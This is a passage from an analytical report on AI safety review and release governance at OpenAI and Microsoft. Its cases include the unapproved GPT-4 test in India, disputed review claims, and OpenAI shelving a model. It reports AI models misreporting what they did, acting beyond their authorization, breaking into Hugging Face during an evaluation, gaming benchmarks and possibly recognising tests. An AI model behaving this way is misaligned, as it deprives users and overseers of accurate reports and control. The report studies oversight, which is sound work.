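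Microsoft's description of the board doesn't include the thresholds. In August 2024, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what the threshold was. They also asked when a product could bypass the review, who could veto a release, and who could overrule the veto.

According to Microsoft, one purpose of the review was to discover what a model could do. But if a capability threshold triggers the review, someone has to estimate the model's abilities before the board examines them, and a team that underestimates its model can conclude in good faith that no review is needed.

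### Bing tests GPT-4 in India

In 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version on Bing users in India. The safety board hadn't approved it.

The test became widely known in June 2024 through Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he recalled being told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test through reports of Bing's strange behavior toward users and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. His mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with the 2021 date Microsoft gave the UK government, unless the companies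 had reorganized the committee in between.

Microsoft's denial made the complaint easier to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later changed its account, and an August 2024 letter from Warren and Trahan cited its admission that it had used an early GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to April 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker, but the letter shows that it came at least 20 months earlier.

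According to Madhyamam's summary, The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI's directors, who oversee the whole company and are separate from the safety board, weren't properly told. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days.

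These accounts don't include Microsoft's reason for going ahead. Its staff may have thought that a limited test wasn't a release and so didn't need approval. Under the rule Microsoft described in 2023, putting GPT-4 into Bing looks like a downstream deployment, but the rule may have been worded differently a year earlier.

It's also unclear whether the test harmed anyone. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. The user had threatened to report Bing's chatbot for being rude, and it replied that nobody would listen. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", so an older model may have written that reply.

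### Whether a small test needs a review

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, discussed the Indian test when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch reports that she thought the test posed little risk but the precedent mattered. If a company skips the review for a harmless model and nothing goes wrong, its staff have a reason to skip it again for a more dangerous one. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where each flight that returned safely despite damaged seals made the next one easier to approve.

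Under cross-examination in a case brought by Musk, Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. This helped OpenAI in the case, but it is irrelevant to whether Microsoft should have waited for the board.

The main argument against reviewing every small test is the staff time it would take. Suppose a company runs 300 small tests a year and a full review takes 60 hours. Reviewing them all would take 18,000 hours, or about ten people working full time. If one test in a hundred has a problem the review would catch, the company spends 6,000 hours per problem found. That is a poor use of time if the problem is a rude reply seen by 500 people, but perhaps a good one if the problem is an assistant about to pay fraudsters.

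Small tests can also reveal problems that a review can't. After a New York Times columnist had a disturbing conversation with Bing in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If every test has to wait for a full review, a company will probably run fewer tests and find more of its problems at launch.

This argument is reasonable for the many minor changes a company makes to a model after the board has reviewed it. It is weaker for the Indian test, which gave the public access to an unreleased model. GPT-4 was due for a board review anyway, so holding the review before the test would mostly have meant a delay, plus some repeated work if the model changed afterward.

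Testing on real users also helps only if someone reads the results. Semafor reports that a customer service representative on the support forum didn't seem to understand the complaints about the chatbot. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said in February 2023 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

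### Murati checks with the general counsel

The other dispute was inside OpenAI. On May 6, 2026, jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

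Murati had asked Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that she made sure the model went through the board anyway. This last detail is less certain than the rest because TokenFeed summarizes other outlets' news.

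These reports of the deposition don't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Windows Central, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a screenshot said to come from Murati's Slack channel. In it, Altman reportedly indicated that the legal team saw no need for the joint board to review GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this, which matches what Murati said about Kwon.

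Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit organizations, to assume that this was true. Schizer said that a company's directors couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because Schizer was responding to an assumption, his answer isn't evidence that the review never took place. If TokenFeed's account is right, Altman gave Murati wrong information but the board still reviewed the model. This version seems more likely because it comes from the testimony of someone who was involved, although the board's own records would settle the matter.

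Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was under oath and describing conversations she had taken part in, but she couldn't know what Altman believed. He might have misunderstood a lawyer, or asked a narrower question than the one Murati put to Kwon.

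### What the directors knew

Helen Toner, another former director, is the source of a third story that is easy to confuse with these two. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The safety board may have rejected the other two or not yet considered them. Either way, its approval wasn't automatic, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

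According to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Toner described a pattern of poor candor at the trial. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had reviewed, so they could hardly object to a missing approval if they believed the safety board had given it.

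Altman testified on May 12. Asked about the directors who fired him, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and blamed misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that when Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Toner and others, he replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He did not explain in either answer what he told Murati about the legal department.

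OpenAI's best evidence on safety came from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and current OpenAI director. According to KTVU, he testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he hadn't seen the company put profit first. But he became a director in August 2024, after both disputes, so he was describing OpenAI as it was after them.

Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. On May 18 an advisory jury found, after less than two hours, that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the court didn't rule on whether OpenAI's safety practices were adequate, whether the Indian test broke the rules, or whether Altman had misled Murati. Musk said he would appeal.

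### How a rule on scope decides

Every review needs a rule that determines which changes it covers. The example of the money helper, the invented banking assistant, shows how much the rule's wording matters. Suppose the company is considering three changes and has one of three possible rules.

| Change | Rule: review every new model | Rule: review every public launch | Rule: review every model above a capability threshold |
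| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the model with a retrained version | Depends on whether a new version is a new model | No review, because the product is already public | Depends on the test score |
| Try an unreleased model on 5,000 customers in one city | Review | Depends on whether a trial is a launch | Depends on the test score |
| Raise the payment limit from $200 to $5,000 | No review | No review | No review |

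The retrained version resembles GPT-4 Turbo, and the trial in one city resembles the Indian test. The words "model" and "launch" leave room for discretion in both cases. The capability threshold moves that discretion to the people who choose the test and decide when to run it, though it looks more objective. None of the rules covers the higher payment limit, which may be the most dangerous of the three changes because a fraudster could now take 25 times as much in one payment.

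The people who apply such a rule often want the launch to go ahead. Microsoft helped run the safety board, but it also owned Bing and was competing with Google. Altman was responsible for OpenAI's products as well as its safety. Even when acting in good faith, a product team under time pressure will naturally think of a borderline change as a test or an update, much as OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be too subtle to announce. The same people usually know the change best, so it makes sense for them to classify it first, but this becomes risky when nobody else checks the classification.

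A wrong decision on scope is also hard to notice later, because the only record of it may be a Slack message. If reviewers find out about the model after its release, they have to argue for withdrawing a product that people already use. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board was in that position with Bing.

Saying that the lawyers have cleared a model can end a discussion as quickly as "Mark decision" did at Meta. It also changes the question from whether the model is safe to whether the company is required to check. Murati could test the claim because she was senior enough to ask the general counsel directly.

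## OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra: a formal test that stopped a release

In the GPT-4 disputes, people at OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about whether a model needed a review. In September 2026 OpenAI tested a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra, judged that it had failed, and canceled the release. Of the eight cases, this is the best evidence that formal review can affect release decisions.

OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. Zeff (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the launch was days or weeks away and that major developers rarely drop a release for safety reasons. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, the day of the report.

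### What the model did worse

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The model was better in other respects, including its writing and its ability to finish harder tasks without help. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying it had also improved on "axes such as model laziness".

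Less laziness and more overreach may have the same cause, since a model that gives up less often is also less likely to stop when it should. Suppose the money helper gets 1,000 tasks and can't finish 100 of them without doing something the user hasn't authorized, such as moving savings to cover a bill.

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops for no good reason | 110 | 10 |
| Stops because it lacks permission | 90 | 40 |
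| Finishes the task | 800 | 950 |
| Finishes by exceeding its permission (included in the row above) | 10 | 60 |

A team that counts finished tasks will see a large improvement. Users may agree, especially if the model doesn't tell them what it did in those 60 cases, so an A/B test could favor the newer model, as one favored HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, and promised afterward to let behavior problems block a launch. It did have tests for the behavior that went wrong in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the results outweighed the gains.

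Jain's statement doesn't include scores or a pass mark. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that it came fairly close, so exactly where the bar was set may have mattered a great deal. OpenAI doesn't always stop a release because a model does worse than its predecessor. It released GPT-5.1 in 2025 despite slightly worse results on emotional reliance. Either the decline was larger this time, or OpenAI considers overreach by an agent more serious.

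### What had happened that summer

OpenAI already had good reasons to take overreach seriously. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. GPT-6.1 Astra was also meant for long, unsupervised work, so those new tests may have been among the ones it failed.

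In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cites two reasons for stronger safeguards: this incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

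A tendency to exceed instructions is much more dangerous in a model like that than in one that can only write text. GPT-6.1 Astra was even better at working alone, so it probably had comparable abilities.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that, as part of its safeguards, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A procedure that halts training and cancels a nearly finished product doesn't fit Meyer and Rowan's description of ceremonial procedures, which survive because they interfere so little with the work.

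### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's written rules for frontier safety are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risks. If it reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be sufficient during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

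The advisory group consists of leaders from across OpenAI. It can only recommend safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its leaders were willing to act on a bad test result. But unless they still wanted to release the model, the case can't show whether the safety staff could have stopped them. The framework would have let the chief executive overrule the safety staff, as employees believed Zuckerberg had done at Meta.

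It is also unclear how far a framework for severe dangers governed this decision, since the model's reported failures were dishonesty and overreach. These failures overlap with severe dangers when a model has Critical cyber capability, because keeping such a model within its instructions is part of making it safe. *Path to Astra* lists alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, among the subjects OpenAI had to address before release. In a less capable model, the same failures might have fallen outside the framework, leaving OpenAI with only its 2025 promise to rely on.

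Other developers also keep the decision inside the company. When the evaluation of frontier safety frameworks appeared in December 2025, Anthropic's policy assigned the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they chose to proceed without stronger safeguards, they had to first tell the board and the trust that helps elect it. Google DeepMind's framework assigned the decision to an "appropriate" governance body without naming one. Anthropic's policy gave a second person a formal role, but none of the three companies gave anyone outside the company a veto.

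Companies can also rewrite these documents. OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Constantin connects the revision with the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI was probably making the rules stricter, but it still sets the threshold it has to meet.

Laws now limit this freedom a little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, but regulators can now compare what the company does with a public document.

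### Why OpenAI held the model back

The simplest explanation is that the tests worked. Jain named two specific problems, and Zeff reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. It was more capable than anything the company had released, and the company was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products.

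A second explanation is that recent incidents had made further mistakes more damaging to OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the Australian government had accused an OpenAI agent of breaching its Medicare platform less than a month earlier. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US government websites in ways it hadn't intended, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). IANS adds that the reports don't connect these incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. But if OpenAI had released a model it knew tended to exceed its instructions, and the model had then entered a hospital's records, it would have found the decision very hard to defend.

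A third possibility is pressure from staff and the public. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and a staff meeting in September at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development that month.

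*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article that draws on internal Slack messages, is evidence that organized staff objections can succeed at OpenAI. However, that dispute seems to have been about the company's political activity, so it is not evidence that staff objections stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

The other releases that month help to separate these explanations. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) recounts that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about a week before the cancellation. The company was under much the same pressure throughout, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. If public alarm alone had been enough to stop a release, GPT-6 Astra would have been the obvious one to stop. Something about GPT-6.1 Astra must have made the difference, most likely its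 test results.

The incidents probably explain why OpenAI gave those results so much weight. The company learned from them which behavior to test for, and its leaders became less willing to overlook a poor score. The same model might well have passed a year earlier, when OpenAI had fewer tests of this kind and had not yet been embarrassed by such incidents. So the first two explanations are both partly right, while the evidence for staff pressure is weaker.

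OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by holding the model back. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and demand was so high that OpenAI, short of computing power, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A further upgrade wasn't urgent. OpenAI also expected its future models to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. The company lost some weeks with a better product, and perhaps a good announcement at its conference. Postponing GPT-6 Astra for a year would have tested its commitment much more, although IANS reports that OpenAI did delay parts of that model's development while it tested safeguards.

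How much the test decided depends partly on whether OpenAI fixed the pass mark before it saw the scores. If it did, the test was a blocking launch criterion in the full sense. If Jain and her colleagues decided only after seeing the scores that they weren't good enough, the test informed a judgment that could have gone the other way. That would still be an improvement on April 2025.

### Robinson's resignation

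Five days after the cancellation, news broke that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach was no longer good enough for such capable systems. He described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices, but he thought the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

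He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As an example of what was going wrong, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address Robinson's point about security, but the company said little about the pace of launches, his main complaint.

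Robinson's argument can be right even though OpenAI cancelled the release, because a test can catch the problem it was designed to catch while the people running it have too little time to look for others. His job gave him a good view of how OpenAI documented its safety work, but he was one employee, and colleagues who stayed might judge the same launches differently. OpenAI's own account of July supports part of his argument, because the company learned about some failures only after staff had begun using the model.

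When a company launches a model every three weeks, reviewers have less time for each one, but executives also lose less by agreeing to a hold because another launch will soon follow. The responsible AI staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often worked toward a single date that nobody wanted to move. OpenAI, by contrast, could drop GPT-6.1 Astra and put its effort into the next version.

OpenAI and Robinson were closer on the need for stricter methods than the resignation suggests. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and other industries with serious accident risks already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement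 learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. Robinson might answer that this difficulty is a reason to wait until the methods are ready.

Michael Sentonas, the president of the security company CrowdStrike, told International Business Times that "the answer isn't to slow AI down" but to give companies the means to move fast without losing control. This position is convenient for him because his company sells security products, but he has a point that a delay alone fixes nothing. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was useful only if OpenAI used the time to fix the two problems.

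### What a test before release can miss

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, particularly in tests for deception. A model that misreports its actions during OpenAI's tests will probably do so with customers too. But a model that behaves well in a test may have recognized the test, or may never have met the situation that would make it misbehave. The cancellation therefore shows that the tests caught one bad model, but not how many others they let through. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) discusses whether the company's fixed tests predict real behavior and whether models can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI also monitors models in training and in use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behavior.

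The decision also concerned only public release. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The bar for internal use is presumably lower. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and the long-running model that surprised OpenAI in July was in limited internal use. Even a perfect launch test would have prevented neither incident, because both happened before launch. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes the general point that risks now appear earlier, during development, and have outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage them.

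OpenAI has begun to add checks at these earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, two days after the company announced its first embedded assessors, divides safeguards between research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the main measures for research. Models train without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research model to stop, and it must stop producing output within 35 seconds.

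OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The rules for training may matter more than the launch test, because an engineer who mistakenly gives a training run internet access can cause an accident months before anyone discusses a release date. An automatic stop doesn't require that engineer to notice the mistake or a manager to agree to a delay, but it does require working monitoring.

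## Forms of oversight that could reach everyday product decisions

OpenAI's automatic stop can end a training run that has reached the internet even if nobody has noticed the mistake. Software can't stop a bad labeling guide or launch date in the same way, because neither looks like a malfunction. Somebody has to see the decision while it can still change, understand what it will do, and have some power over it. Companies could arrange most of this themselves, and since October 2026 two of them have also given outsiders some access.

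### Written records of targets, labels and rewards

When a team chooses a target variable, a set of labels or a reward signal, it can write a page on what it chose, what it rejected and why, who agreed, and what would make it reconsider. CarCorp's team could have written that it wanted to predict a particular dealer's decision but had too few such decisions on file, so it would instead predict whether the borrower's credit score was above 500. It could have added that a borrower with a score of 480 might not reach any dealer, even one who would have said yes. A lawyer or manager reading that page could have objected before Alex built anything.

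Such records catch a schema choice earlier than anything else discussed here, and each might take an hour to write. But they stop nothing unless somebody reads them, and people record only what they recognize as a choice. The client that sent seven ethnicities to Sofia may well have considered the list a detail. A company can partly solve the problem of unrecognized choices by requiring an entry whenever certain files change, such as the labels, the reward weights or an agent's list of tools. For reward signals, the training software should produce the record. When the penalty was applied to the wrong text, engineers writing a record by hand would have written that the run penalized shortcuts, because they believed it did.

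The law professor Ari Waldman, who studied privacy work inside technology companies, gives the best reason to doubt that more records would help. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarize his argument, the companies produced extensive documentation and followed procedures that didn't require any particular result, so users got weak protection. The companies also limited how much privacy staff dealt with product teams. Other research had found privacy staff setting up internal audits and their own engineering teams, but Waldman argues that they were "so constrained by antiprivacy organizational structures" that their work ended up serving the companies' interest in collecting data. An AI company could likewise fill a database with records that nobody in charge reads and show it to a regulator as proof of care.

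This objection is strongest against records that require only a statement. In the clinic with two places for home visits, a team could write that it had "considered whether spending reflects need" without doing anything. If the team instead had to compare the model's ranking with doctors' judgments of 20 patients and report the disagreements, an empty entry would be harder to write. Waldman's evidence also comes from companies that made money from the data their privacy staff were supposed to protect. CarCorp benefited only from its target being cheap, not from its being bad, so a record might have met less resistance there.

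### Pass marks set in advance

A blocking launch criterion works best if the team writes down the pass mark before anyone knows the score. Otherwise people who want to ship will find reasons why 91 percent is nearly as good as 95. Fixing the number isn't enough, though. Suppose the money helper must refuse at least 95 of 100 staged frauds, and its true refusal rate is only 90 percent. Its chance of passing by luck is

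P(at least 95 refusals out of 100) ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percent. If the team can write a fresh set of 100 frauds after each failure and try again, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

So the plan also has to fix the test, the number of attempts, and who may waive a failure.

The criterion takes effect late but has real power, as the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. With it, the responsible AI staff could also have answered the engineers who asked whether they needed 80 or 85 percent. It wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. CarCorp's borrowers wouldn't have been helped either, because a model that accurately predicted a bad target would have passed.

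A known test can also lose its value. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so a good score on that test is less reassuring than a good score on a test the model had never trained on.

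### Who decides that a review applies

Both GPT-4 disputes began when somebody decided, or reportedly decided, that the safety board didn't need to do a review. A company can give that decision to a person outside the product team, who reads a short description of every change and can send any change to review. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati more or less did this job by checking with the general counsel. It would have been harder in India, where Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice. An independent person at OpenAI would have made no difference there unless Microsoft was unable to run the model before the board released it.

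An outside reviewer may also disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's account of whether its models were speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR couldn't determine whether they had, even after seeing a private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. At that speed, an outside reviewer can correct the company's next report but can't delay a product trial that starts in a few days.

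### A tester's right to stop a launch, and internal audit

OpenAI promised in 2025 to let testers' impressions block a release, but didn't say how many testers would have to be uneasy. A simpler rule would let any tester impose a short hold, during which someone senior would have to read the objection and answer it in writing. If the Model Behavior team had held HH for three days, OpenAI could at least have asked them what seemed off.

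The total delay depends mostly on how long each hold lasts. Suppose a company ships 50 updates a year and two of them are bad. The testers object to both, and wrongly to six of the 48 good ones. If each of these eight objections holds an update for three days, the company accepts 24 days of delay, spread over the year, to stop two bad releases. If each hold instead lasts until everyone agrees, the delays could add up to months, and managers would soon prefer testers who don't object.

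Such a right also makes objecting part of someone's job, whereas Sam and Dave had to object on their own initiative. But a chief executive who grants the right can withdraw it or overrule the person who uses it. At Meta, a three-day hold wouldn't have settled the safety staff's differences with Zuckerberg.

Internal auditors work after the event. They check whether teams followed the rules, and they should report to the directors rather than to the executives whose launches they examine. Suppose a company makes 5,000 changes a year and wrongly classes 100 of them, or 2 percent, as too small for review. If auditors draw 100 changes at random, they have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of these mistakes, since

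1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Auditors have only a 2 percent chance of finding a particular change, such as one that empties someone's account. Audits are therefore a good way to expose bad habits but are unlikely to prevent a given accident. Auditors might have found that Meta's lax content standards didn't match its strict general policy, or that a training penalty applied to the wrong text, if they had compared documents and settings instead of asking staff whether they had followed the process.

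### Whether the decision-maker understands the decision

Someone can sign a record, test result or audit without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, but developers are now in a hurry, and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

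Their method has two parts. In a shared file called the Understanding Basis, the team justifies its understanding in four ways:

- **Internal coherence:** the argument for safety holds together.
- **Tethering:** it rests on evidence and fact.
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** its simplifications are true enough for this decision. The term comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.
- **External coherence:** it fits what people outside the project know, or explains why it doesn't.

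The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the decision, why the company framed it as it did, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, they must show they can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also state what they don't understand and whether it matters.

The idea of a felicitous falsehood fits several of the cases well. "A thumbs-up means a good reply" is false, but it is true enough for finding replies with broken formatting, though not for deciding whether a chatbot flatters people. "Dealers finance people with scores above 500" was a similar simplification at CarCorp. If the teams had been required to list their simplifications and say what each was good enough for, somebody might have questioned these two.

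Asking for a prediction would also take little effort. Before releasing HH, an executive could have predicted what it would tell a user who thought the neighbors were spying on them, then typed in such a message to check. One of Meta's reviewers could have tried to predict how a contractor would mark a romantic reply to a 15-year-old, and a reviewer who hadn't read that page would have had trouble doing so.

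So far the evidence for the method is thin. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that working through it changed the decision, the system and the argument for safety. But they evaluated the method themselves, and they did not try their tests of the decision-maker's understanding on anyone. A well-coached executive might pass the tests without understanding the risk. The tests also would not stop someone who understands the risk and accepts it, as Zuckerberg may have done with parental controls.

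Barrett and colleagues also found that companies building on a rented model would benefit from a safety case for that model, which they could use in their own safety cases. Model developers don't currently supply these, so a team like the ones at IBM has to describe a system whose main part it can't examine.

### Assessors who work inside the developer

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model isn't enough because some of the worst dangers may arise much earlier in development, as the Hugging Face incident did. For example, a model might start running without permission inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether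 its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment, and access similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

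A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ a good deal.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
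| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

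Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides each request for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. The assessors can therefore bypass the executives, which nobody at Meta seems to have been able to do.

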